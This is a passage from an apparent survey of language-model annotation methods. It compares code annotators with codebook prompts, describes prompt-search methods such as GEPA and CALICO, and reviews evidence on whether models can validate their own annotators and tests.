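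The opposite error is matching the right word in the wrong sense, as with the parcel "held up at customs" or the YouTube comment containing "like". Language models can make this error too. For a query about the name of a baby nurse, Sonnet gave a 2 to a passage that defines the name Fatima as "baby's nurse". The programs correctly gave it a 0.

Other errors come from what the writer model put into the code. The printed program for the Salvation Army query contains the years 1865 and 1878 as constants, so the model supplied the answer from memory, and a wrong date would have made every grade that depended on it unreliable. A program for a query about whale watching in California accepts an article only if it names Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere, a threshold that the query doesn't specify.

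All these errors are repeatable as long as the program stays the same. The program gives the cold-bridging passage a 0 on every run, and a person can trace the 0 to one pattern, change that pattern, and list every label that changes as a result. If the writer model writes the program again, however, the code will differ, and two such rewrites changed alpha on a collection by up to 0.024.

Running three programs instead of one raised alpha by only 0.016 to 0.031. It could not help with cold bridging, because all three programs had the same gap. Disagreement among the programs also does not show where they fail. On three collections, Agichtein and colleagues found no correlation between how often a query's programs disagreed and how well they matched NIST. The near-copies among keyword rules had the same problem, which is one form of shared error.

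### Whether readable code is checked code

Advocates of code annotators often say that people can inspect them. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) presents this as a main advantage. The paper uses a model to translate a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a piece of writing, into Python functions that score a response on each criterion. It then tests whether the total score is higher for the better of two responses.

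The best programs chose correctly in 53% of pairs on health questions, 91% on arguments and 75% on general helpfulness. A smaller model applying the written rubric directly scored 52%, 76% and 62%. Each program figure is the best of nine variants, with a different variant winning on each task, and 53% is barely above chance. The comparison also depends on the model that applies the rubric. On arguments, another model, asked for scores from 1 to 10 instead of yes or no, reached 90%, nearly matching the best program. Agichtein and colleagues tried a similar method in ExecJudges, with a separate check for each criterion, but it brought no improvement because each added check can fail on a phrase it doesn't list.

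The printed code is readable, but it contains mistakes. Dhole and colleagues themselves point out that a function written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 declares a maximum score of 20, although its parts add up to 19. Another mistake is in the program that GPT-5.5 wrote for judging arguments. It looks for words that signal a conclusion, including "so", but checks only whether those letters occur anywhere in the text. "There is no reason" therefore earns credit for stating a conclusion and for linking it logically to its support, because "reason" contains "so". Elsewhere the same program matches whole words correctly. It still picked the better argument in 81% of pairs, so the fault could not be seen from its overall score.

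Neither team measured whether people can find such mistakes. Dhole and colleagues say they did not evaluate how interpretable the programs are to humans, and Agichtein and colleagues say the same about reading and checking theirs. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence. It describes a system in which people and a model revise labelling functions together. The team first asked five people about existing tools, and two of them found it hard to grasp what the functions did overall. The sample is very small, but the difficulty is easy to believe, because someone can understand each of twenty rules without knowing what they do together to 30,000 reviews.

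The amount of code is another obstacle to checking it. ExecJudges produced 237 programs for Robust04 with a median length of 73 lines, or roughly 17,000 lines of Python in total. Few teams would read that much code when it saves them only a few dollars on labelling.

Some errors are also easier than others to find by reading the code. A careful reader of the durability pattern might well think of parcels held up at customs, because the pattern contains the words "held up". The two winters are much harder to think of, because nothing in the code suggests them.

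## Annotators written as prompts

A prompt annotator depends on a clear statement of the rule, not on a list of phrases. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, rewrote three political science codebooks for use by models and gave each category the same parts:

- the exact label to return
- a definition, usually one sentence long
- clarifications of what else counts and what does not
- where available, an example that belongs in the category and one that doesn't

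A task instruction goes at the top of the prompt and a reminder of the output format at the end. BFRS, one of the codebooks, covers political violence in Pakistan and defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds that neither group can be a state force, so students fighting the police belong under a different label. Correct labeling depends heavily on such boundary rules, because the definition alone would count that clash as a riot.

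The new layout helped on two of the three codebooks. With the small open model Mistral-7B, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on BFRS and from 0.51 to 0.65 on reports of American protests. On sentences from party manifestos it made no real difference.

Prompt annotators have two sources of error that code annotators don't. The model that applies the prompt learned a meaning of "riot" in training, and may use it instead of the codebook's definition. Its labels can also change when someone rewords the prompt without changing the rule.

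### The codebook and the model's own idea of the category

The first problem matters because researchers define the same word differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four published definitions of protest. The conflict database ACLED requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and online protests. CAMEO, a scheme for coding news events, treats strikes as a type of protest. A human coder who comes across a strike will ask the researcher whether it counts, but a model given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label without making the researcher decide.

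*Codebook LLMs* proposes seven tests of whether a model can follow a codebook. Four need no human labels. They check whether the model returns only permitted labels, matches a definition copied from the codebook to the right label, does the same for a copied example, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. The other three need labelled texts. One adds a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model must answer correctly with and without each addition. Another replaces the label names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, and the last shuffles the names among the definitions.

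Halterman and Keith ran these tests on BFRS. Three of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters did well on the simple recall tests, but all four were sensitive to the order of the categories. The two that went on to the harder tests did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the label names were generic or shuffled. With the clarifications and examples removed, Mistral-7B scored higher with label names alone than with names and definitions.

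*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the shuffling test. Across ten shuffles of the protest codebook, Mistral-7B gave the label that the shuffled codebook required for 11% of reports and the original label for 56%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the shuffled protest codebook on 24.5% of 200 reports and never did so on the manifestos. Fine-tuning two smaller models on human labels made them more accurate under the normal codebook, but this didn't mean they followed the definitions more closely. With shuffled definitions, fine-tuning raised their agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points, while agreement with the supplied definitions changed by between −4 and +2 points.

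The shuffling test is harsh, though, because the model has to write "rally" for something everybody calls a march. No real codebook would require that, and people might find it hard too. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, ran a more realistic test on newer models. They used Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B to label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules.

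For every concept and model, changing the definition changed more labels than rewording it did. With Sonnet, swapping protest definitions changed 47.1% of labels on average, while rewording them changed 12.0%. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school asking a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under ACLED's minimum of three people and rejected it under another dataset's minimum of 50, citing the number. This is good evidence that current models use the definition, but the study has no human labels to show whether they use it correctly.

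One of its comparisons reveals errors without human labels. The team used two definitions of assassination, identical except that one required the target to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, yet between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts accepted under the stricter definition were not accepted under the looser one.

A model's stated confidence is unlikely to expose such a mismatch. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine somewhat older models on toxicity datasets. When they supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted but the reported confidence did not fall. Asking the model to explain toxicity in its own words gave a better warning. The closer its explanation was to the dataset's definition, the more accurate its labels tended to be, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for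 the dataset. This check takes little effort and needs no labelled texts.

### Wording, order and neighbouring texts

The effect of rewording a prompt depends on the kind of change, the task and the text. In one experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, restructuring a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms changed them by only about 3. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* reports much greater instability on tasks that require interpretation than on tasks that depend on outside knowledge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 64 versions of a prompt and reports that the labels often varied most on texts that people also disagreed about, though this differed between models.

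The order of the categories in a codebook can also affect the labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying political events. Reversing the order changed 21.2% of the labels but barely changed accuracy (0.619 before, 0.625 after), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

Some of this variation occurs even when the wording stays the same. Mamaev and colleagues reran some of Sonnet's prompts unchanged and got a different label for 12.2% of the assassination texts they rechecked. Rewording the assassination definitions changed 12.1% of labels. The reruns covered only 182 labels in total, but for this concept the apparent effect of rewording may just be ordinary variation between runs.

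Texts can also affect one another's labels when they are sent in the same request. Sonnet received up to 50 texts at a time. For one definition of fake news, it labelled every text in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "exclude", so the 600 labels were in effect twelve judgements. Rerunning one of the four "indeterminate" batches changed all 50 labels. The texts were single-sentence claims that lacked the facts needed to apply the definition, so Sonnet had little information to base its labels on.

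### From codebook to prompt in CALICO

Writing and maintaining prompts by hand becomes tedious when a codebook has many questions. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a web application that automates much of this work. A model reads the codebook, a PDF or spreadsheet, and extracts each question with its labels, definitions, instructions and examples. The application flags missing or inconsistent fields, and the user can correct the result. The application then assembles a separate prompt for each question and keeps any dependencies between questions, such as when one applies only after a certain answer to another.

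Users without labelled texts can read a first set of the tool's labels and describe what is wrong in plain language. For example, someone using the durability codebook might comment that the tool keeps accepting reviews written on the day of delivery. CALICO turns the comment into a general rule, shows how the prompt would change, and saves a new version only if the user approves it. This is more than self-validation because the corrections come from a person, but that person sees only the errors in the texts they read.

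Users with labelled texts can have the system search for a better prompt automatically.

### Searching for a better prompt

The basic search splits the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from its errors on the training texts, results on the validation texts determine whether a new prompt replaces the old one, and the test texts remain unused until the end.

```
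best = prompt made from the codebook
repeat R times:
    errors    = training texts where best disagrees with the person
    criticism = model("what do these errors have in common?", best, errors)
    candidate = model("rewrite the prompt to fix this", best, criticism)
    if score(candidate, validation) > score(best, validation):
        best = candidate
report score(best, test) once
```

For example, the first prompt for the durability question might ask the model to answer 1 if the reviewer says the item is durable. A person has labelled 40 validation reviews, with extra positive cases added to make sure there are enough. The numbers are invented.

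| Round | Change to the prompt | Correct out of 40 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 31 | |
| 1 | guesses and first impressions count as 0 | 35 | yes |
| 2 | reports that the item wore out count as 1 | 38 | yes |
| 3 | require at least three months of use | 35 | no |

In round 1, the training errors include "these boots will last for ever" from someone whose boots arrived the day before. The prompt accepts predictions, so the model adds a rule against them. Round 2 fixes the handling of reviews that discuss durability without calling the boots durable, such as a complaint that the soles split after a year.

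In round 3, the remaining training error concerns a jumper that fell apart in its second wash. The person gave it a 0 because two washes are not long use. From that one case, the model writes a rule that requires at least three months of use. The rule rejects "the seams held up after 30 washes" because it doesn't mention a length of time. The validation score drops, so the search goes back to the prompt from round 2.

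The model's explanation of the errors is unverified, like AutoQual's assessment of its own tools, but the rewrite is kept or rejected based on human labels. This protects against plausible but harmful rules like the one in round 3. However, the best prompt is chosen from many by its score on 40 reviews, so part of that score may be luck.

In methods from 2023 and 2024, the written criticism was called a "textual gradient". It indicates how to change the prompt, just as a gradient in ordinary machine learning indicates how to change a model's numerical weights to reduce its errors. In OPRO, another early method, the model is shown previous prompts with their scores and asked for a better one.

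GEPA, a newer method, also has a model reflect in words on errors, but it keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single best one. A prompt stays in the pool if it does best on at least some validation texts, even if its average is lower. For example, one prompt might work well on guesses while another works well on complaints, and later rewrites can build on either. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and labelled examples to include in the prompt.

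CALICO offers all three, along with its own ReflectAgent, which turns errors into a list of rules that users can read and edit. It also checks whether any validation or test text appears word for word in the final prompt.

Yuan and colleagues compared the four methods on messages that people had sent to AI companions. Two trained coders had labelled the messages on four questions about how much users disclosed about themselves, with 124 to 330 labelled messages per question. GPT-5.4-mini applied the prompts, and the table shows its average accuracy against coder A's labels on the test messages.

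| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt made from the codebook | 58.5% |
| OPRO | 61.5% |
| ReflectAgent | 71.5% |
| GEPA | 73.8% |
| MIPROv2 | 73.9% |

The last three are too close to rank, because scores on single questions often varied by several points between runs. The averages also combine very different results on individual questions. On whether a disclosure was a confession, ReflectAgent raised agreement with coder A from 52.6% to 82.0%, but agreement with coder B only from 49.6% to 50.1%. On depth of disclosure, agreement with coder A fell from 61.0% to 58.7%.

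The two coders agreed on intimacy only 34.8% of the time, and the team used this disagreement to test what the search had learned. A prompt tuned on coder A's labels matched A on 75.2% of the test messages and B on 41.0%. One tuned on B's labels matched B on 71.4% and A on 51.4%. The test had only 35 messages, but the pattern is clear enough. Each search had learned one person's reading of the codebook, and another labeller could equally well have given a 1 to the jumper that fell apart in its second wash.

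A prompt search can also hide a fault in the codebook by finding wording that works around it. In one case from *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a codebook distinguished claiming credit, sharing credit and merely describing an outcome, but did not specify whether a speaker who describes a good result they helped produce is claiming credit. Different models made similar mistakes, which suggested that the problem was in the codebook or the human labels rather than in one model. The right response in such a case is to decide the question and add the answer to the codebook. In a related approach, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to choose cases for experts to review when they revise a codebook.

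### How much better the labels get

The gains from richer prompts vary widely. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) reports one of the smallest. The table compares it with the results of He and colleagues on political events and of Mishra and colleagues on violence and protests. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

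| Task | Models | Prompt before and after | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,033 political events, 15 categories | four open models, 7–9 billion parameters | label names; definitions, rules and examples | macro-F1 0.457 to 0.633 |
| 4,496 reports of violence, 12 categories | Llama-3.3-70B | label names; full codebook | F1 0.591 to 0.704 |
| 1,010 protest reports, 8 categories | Llama-3.3-70B | label names; full codebook | F1 0.664 to 0.652 |
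| 263 security comments, 9 yes-or-no codes | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max | code names; definitions and examples | kappa 0.37 to 0.42 |

A codebook seems to help most when the label names don't make the coding rules clear. In the political events task, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding. Nobody could infer these rules from the names. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the richer codebook raised F1 from 0.893 to 0.914. For the protest reports, a model can probably get most of what it needs from names like "march" and "rally".

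The security comments came from computer science students who had looked for vulnerabilities in code. Four people had labelled the comments for features such as whether the student mentioned a variable, a line of code or a possible exploit. Camporese and colleagues gave each model four prompts of increasing detail, but average kappa was no higher with the last two than with the second. It was 0.37 with the label names alone, 0.42 with definitions and examples, 0.35 after adding other annotators' labels, and 0.42 with pairs of similar comments that people had labelled differently, along with explanations.

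The paper is inconsistent about which step mattered. Its text credits the definitions, but that step had a p-value of 0.037, above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.017. The recovery from 0.35 to 0.42 had a p-value of 0.004, which is below the threshold.

Some of the failure may also come from the setup. The models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet through a chat interface, and several candidates dropped out because they returned the wrong number of rows. With the third prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method. The codebook is also inconsistent in one place, where it defines a code as mentioning line numbers but gives a positive example that says only "in this line". The human benchmark of 0.97 is generous, because the reviewers judged labels they could already see. The results are still poor, but they don't rule out that some prompt could work.

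A longer prompt is not always better. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested eight commercial models on election manifestos, where each sentence gets one of 56 codes. Attaching the entire coding handbook did not help in their pilot runs, so they used a short prompt with code titles, decision rules and eight examples. The four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the exact code for 31% to 48% of sentences and the right broad policy area for 53% to 65%. Perfect scores aren't possible here because the human coders sometimes gave the same sentence different codes. This happened in 161 of the 590 cases where a sentence appeared more than once in a manifesto, perhaps because the surrounding text differed.

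Labelled examples can produce much larger gains than definitions. For each new report of violence, Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar labelled reports to Mistral-7B's codebook prompt, which raised F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. But taking the most common label among those 20 reports, without a language model, recovered 93% of that gain, so the examples helped mainly by supplying the answers to similar cases.

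This makes old examples risky after a codebook changes. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned all the definitions but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new codebook was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore also relabel the examples in the prompt.

Two broader estimates are more modest. Across the 64 prompt versions in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, explicit classification rules added about 0.03 to average agreement with people, more than any other part of the prompt. Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and automatic refinement corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the task name. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct.

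### Choosing between code and a prompt

Prompts cost more to run than programs because a model has to read every text, usually along with the codebook. The BFRS codebook is about 2,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while a typical report has 28 words. Labelling a million reports one at a time means processing about two billion tokens of codebook. Putting many texts into one request cuts this cost but can go wrong, as it did with the fake news batches. A program costs almost nothing to run, but, as with ExecJudges, writing one is worthwhile only for a large enough collection.

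A saved program keeps giving the same labels, but a saved prompt may not, because its labels also depend on a model that the provider controls. Fang and colleagues warn that commercial models can change without notice and that older versions may disappear. A team can largely avoid this by storing an open model itself. When Mamaev and colleagues reran Gemma and Qwen on a second platform, about 99% of the labels stayed the same.

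Changing the model can alter the labels far more than rerunning the same one. With the same ACLED prompt and the same 3,249 texts, Qwen labelled 22.4% as protests, Gemma 29.7% and Sonnet 54.4%. Updating a model will probably change the labels less than switching to another model family, but a team can only find out by testing the new version. If it has kept its labelled texts, it can run them through that version and compare the results before labelling anything else.

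Code misses wording it doesn't list, while prompts do badly when a codebook departs from ordinary usage. One manifesto category on support for welfare excludes education, but Mistral-7B applied it to a sentence about education funding. Prompts can also go wrong when the text lacks a fact that the rule requires, such as the size of a crowd. Under one definition of protest, Gemma labelled 63.2% of the texts "indeterminate", and it would have had to guess on all of them if the prompt had allowed only yes or no.

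On political events, He and colleagues report an F1 of 0.463 for an older coder based on dictionaries and patterns. The small models scored 0.457 with label names alone and 0.633 with the full codebook, so they outperformed the older coder only when the prompt included the rules. A hybrid system from 2024 scored 0.824 by having a language model judge whether a text supports hand-written statements such as "X promised aid to Y", then using a fixed decision tree to turn those judgements into a label. The model handles variation in wording, while the tree applies the researchers' distinctions.

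## What a model finds when it checks its own annotator

A model can write an annotator in a minute or two, but testing whether it works requires texts labelled by people. Many systems therefore have the model that wrote the tool check its output and decide whether it is good enough. AutoQual uses its "validate tool" prompt for this decision.

When a model validates an annotator it wrote, the only outside input is the texts. Running the code, asking another company's model, or having a person label the texts would each add a result or an opinion that the model didn't supply.

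Tests that the model writes itself are only partly an external check. For the question about durability after long use, the model might decide that "bought last week, seems durable" should get a 0. Python then runs the tool on that sentence, which is the external part. A pass means that the tool agrees with an expected answer written by the same model.

### The argument for self-validation

The case for letting a model check its own annotator has three premises:

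1. Judging a tool's output is easier than writing the tool.
2. The check gives the model evidence that it lacked when it wrote the tool, namely how the tool behaves on real texts.
3. The model makes different mistakes as a checker than it made as a writer.

The argument holds only if all three conditions are met, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the writer will approve them no matter how easy the judging is or how good the evidence is.

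### Is judging easier than writing?

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that producing a proof requires finding a whole chain of valid steps, while checking one only requires going through them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, but also cites work in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them.

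How much advantage a language model has when it checks an annotator depends on the kind of tool. It has an advantage over keyword rules, because the rules' writer has to foresee how thousands of reviewers will phrase things, while a model checking a label only has to read one review. For example, "Still going strong two winters on" is hard to foresee but easy to understand.

This advantage mostly disappears with a prompt annotator. To decide whether a label is right, the checker must decide what the label should be, which is the job the prompt already gave the labelling model. AutoQual's checker may still do better than its labeller, because a cheaper model does the labelling. But that benefit comes from using a better model, and having the better model label everything would bring the same benefit at a higher price.

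Research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside feedback, points the same way, and the early results were bad. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from ScriptoriumWS's), models answered a question, criticised their answer and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school maths problems, and GPT-3.5's from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions.

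Huang and colleagues traced some of the gains reported in earlier papers to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But the questions have five options, and picking at random among those not yet tried would have reached about 88% in two rounds.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the revision prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When the team added those instructions to the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

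Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the wording of the review prompts caused much of the damage. Asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then switches to "tropical forest" when asked to find problems. With neutral wording and the randomness setting at zero, accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to 76.49% at best. That is a gain of about seven questions out of 1,221, so the neutral wording mainly prevented harm.

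Newer models do better, but only on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions (BBEH) and expert exam questions (HLE). In the logic puzzles, the model must make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. The table shows the share of questions on which the answer changed in each direction.

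| Task and model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| HLE multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the exam questions, Gemini changed many of its answers, and its score rose by about one point. Across the sub-tasks of BBEH, the average gain tended to be larger where two language models had rated the answers easier to verify (correlation 0.65). On sub-tasks that were neither verifiable nor demanding, such as film recommendations, the models' scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

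Annotation tasks cover much of this range. If a codebook requires at least 50 protesters and the report mentions a dozen, the check is nearly as mechanical as solving a logic puzzle. Deciding whether a remark about "quality that lasts" reports long use is closer to recommending a film.

How the system presents the tool may matter too. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models miss errors in an answer they are still writing but catch the same errors when they appear as someone else's work. A loop that presents the tool for inspection in a new conversation should therefore miss fewer errors than one that only asks the model whether it is sure.

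### What a sample of outputs can reveal

AutoQual's writer model drafts a tool from the feature's description alone, so running the tool on real reviews produces new evidence. How much the model can learn from that evidence depends on the kind of error the tool makes.

| Error | Example with the durability question | Can the writer model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or wrong format | The tool returns "maybe" | Yes, and so can a script |
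| Constant output | Every review gets a 0 | Sometimes |
| Wrong label on a sampled text | "Held up at customs" gets a 1 | Yes, if it reads carefully |
| Misread definition | "These boots will last for ever" gets a 1 | Not while it misreads the definition in the same way |
| Case absent from the sample | The coat on its second child gets a 0 | No |

An annotation tool can return the same value for every text in a sample and still be correct. If one review in ten discusses long use, a random sample of ten contains no such review about a third of the time, and a perfect tool would then return 0 for all ten.

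The sample helps most with obvious mistakes on texts in it. A model shown a 1 next to a complaint about customs has enough information to flag the error. But the durability pattern missed only six reviews in a hundred, so a sample of ten would more often than not contain none of them.

A larger sample doesn't help either if the model has misread a definition, because it would mark the labels on a hundred more reviews like the one about the boots as correct. An explicit line in the codebook can reveal the error if the checker reads the codebook and not just a short description of the feature.

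One study outside text annotation gives some indication of whether new evidence helps. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which a model edits code that produces a picture, for example to remove the teeth from a cartoon shark. A model then checks the edit and sends it back if necessary. Eight people rated nearly 4,000 distinct results.

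When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own edits from the code alone, people judged 68% of the edits it accepted to be perfect. When it checked the pictures instead, that figure rose to 76%, but the model also rejected more of the perfect edits. The smaller Qwen3-VL-30B could not interpret the pictures, so using them instead of the code raised its figure only from 30% to 32%.

Reux and colleagues also included a control that most studies of self-checking lack, replacing the checker with a fixed message that the edit had not been applied and should be. For Qwen, this worked about as well as its own check, so most of Qwen's gain from checking itself may have come from trying again. The fixed message hurt Gemini's results, because about three quarters of Gemini's first edits were already perfect. Gemini's own check added about two perfect edits per hundred at best. A checker that compared each picture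 with ones people had marked as perfect brought the total to 85 per hundred.

The task a reviewing model is given can matter as much as what it is shown. In *Taurus* (Hu and Sharma, 2026), a program outlined the aorta in CT scans and a Claude model reviewed the outlines. In the first version, the model was free to correct whatever it found. Its review improved the scores on only two of six datasets, and those gains were smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same scan.

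In the final version, the program looks for particular mistakes, such as an aneurysm drawn at half its size, and offers the model a choice of corrections. After review, the median score on 38 test scans rose from 0.647 to 0.805, with 24 scans improving and 5 getting worse. Hu and Sharma wrote these checks after studying where earlier versions had failed, partly on the test scans themselves, so the gain depends on people having found the errors first. A team checking the durability tool could similarly ask whether it accepts predictions, rather than whether it is satisfactory, but someone would first have to identify predictions as a possible problem.

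The model also gave each outline in the first version an overall verdict. On four of the six datasets, these verdicts separated failed outlines from acceptable ones poorly, scoring between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did well on the other two, scoring 0.82 and 0.85. On one of those two, the model caught every scan whose orientation was recorded wrongly, an error that had often put the outline on the spine.

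### Tests that the model writes for itself

Programming offers firmer evidence about self-checking than annotation does, because hidden reference tests can show whether an ordinary program was right. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and had each model write tests for its own faulty programs. They left out programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, to avoid faults that any test would find.

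Tests written after the code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%. Tests written from both the description and the code caught only 1.9 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the code alone, which suggests that a model that has seen the code largely judges correctness by it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for answers to verification questions didn't close the gap. Models that reason before answering also did worse when they saw the code, with GPT-5-mini catching 12.9 percentage points fewer faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a related experiment in which only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

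An annotation loop could easily adopt the better arrangement. The model would label the sampled reviews in a new conversation, using the codebook but without seeing the tool or its outputs, and a script would compare the two sets of labels. AutoQual shows the model the reviews and the tool's outputs together, which encourages it to accept labels it would not have chosen. However, the new labels would still come from the same model, and even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults in the programs.

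*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) examines what the test writer knows. Claude models wrote small functions from a one-line request, and 30 of 48 drafts were faulty, mostly because they mishandled unusual or invalid input. The same model then wrote tests under different instructions.

| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught, of 30 |
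|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 |

The perfect score is not surprising, since the rules named the cases that the drafts got wrong. It is more informative that the model found so little without the rules, even though it could test every one of those cases once it knew about them. On three trickier functions, tests written without the rules also rejected correct code in 33% of checks because the model had invented requirements, while tests based on the rules never rejected correct code.

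The codebook's boundary rules serve this purpose for an annotator. A checker told only that the feature is "long-term performance" is like the test writer given only the one-line request. If it is also given a rule that guesses count as 0, it can look for guesses. This works only for boundaries that somebody has written down. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 faulty drafts instead of 30.

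The models also reread and revised their code without any tests. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, broke three correct functions and fixed none. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% correct to 50%, and Opus 4.8 stayed at 54%.

Repairing a program with wrong tests can leave it worse than not testing it at all. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models from 2024 write ten tests per problem and repair their programs whenever a test failed. Between 44% and 59% of these sets of tests were entirely correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of a set of basic problems on its first attempt. Two rounds of repair with correct tests raised this to 97.6%, while two rounds with its own tests lowered it to 87.2%.

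The model's own tests lowered the result on easier problems because nearly all of the programs were already right, so a failed test more often meant a bad test than a bad program. On harder problems, where GPT-4o started at 46.0%, its own tests raised the result to 49.1% when the feedback was only that a program had failed.

It was safer to let the models follow a program's intermediate values without comparing the result with an expected answer. On one set of basic problems, this raised GPT-4o's score from 76.5% to 79.1%, whereas detailed feedback from its own tests had left it unchanged. That fits the idea that seeing a tool at work is useful in itself, as long as the model doesn't also judge it by a wrong standard of its own.

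### The tutoring study

The strongest result in favour of self-checking in text annotation comes from *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the learning analytics conference LAK 2026. The study used transcripts of 30 maths sessions from UPchieve, a charity whose volunteers tutor American students by chat. Each of the 1,881 tutor utterances gets one of eleven codes, such as giving praise, giving a hint, prompting, or probing the student's thinking.

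Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each labelled every utterance. In self-verification, each model then checked its own labels against the codebook's definitions and examples, and kept or changed each one. In cross-verification, one of the other models did the checking, which makes six pairs of labeller and checker.

Mean kappa against the reference labels was 0.32 without verification, 0.64 with self-verification and 0.44 with cross-verification. The gains were largest for codes that depend on the tutor's intention, like prompting and probing, where kappa had often been below 0.20. Kappa for praise was already above 0.60 without verification and had less room to improve.

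Unlike AutoQual's loop, which judges a tool from a sample, this procedure reviews every label, so sampling can't cause it to miss a case. The model also never has to rewrite a rule. Both differences make self-checking easier, and doubling the agreement would be a strong result.

The reference labels are a problem because they came partly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models under test. Gemini and one of the authors each coded all the utterances, and they disagreed on 501, or 26.63%. A reviewer with tutoring experience then chose between the two labels without knowing which was the model's, and sided with Gemini 53.23% of the time. The reference consists of the 1,380 labels on which the author and Gemini agreed, plus the reviewer's choices. Gemini's original labels therefore match it on about 1,647 of 1,881 utterances, or 88%, and the author's match it on 86%.

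With eleven codes, 88% agreement would normally give a kappa of about 0.8 or more. In the experiment, however, the three models' unverified labels had an average kappa of 0.32, and Gemini's were not clearly better than the others'.

Averaging may explain some of this, because the 0.32 is a mean over codes and a rare code counts as much as a common one. But 88% agreement would produce so low a mean only if roughly four fifths of the utterances fell under a few easy codes and nearly all the errors were among the rest. That seems unlikely for maths tutoring.

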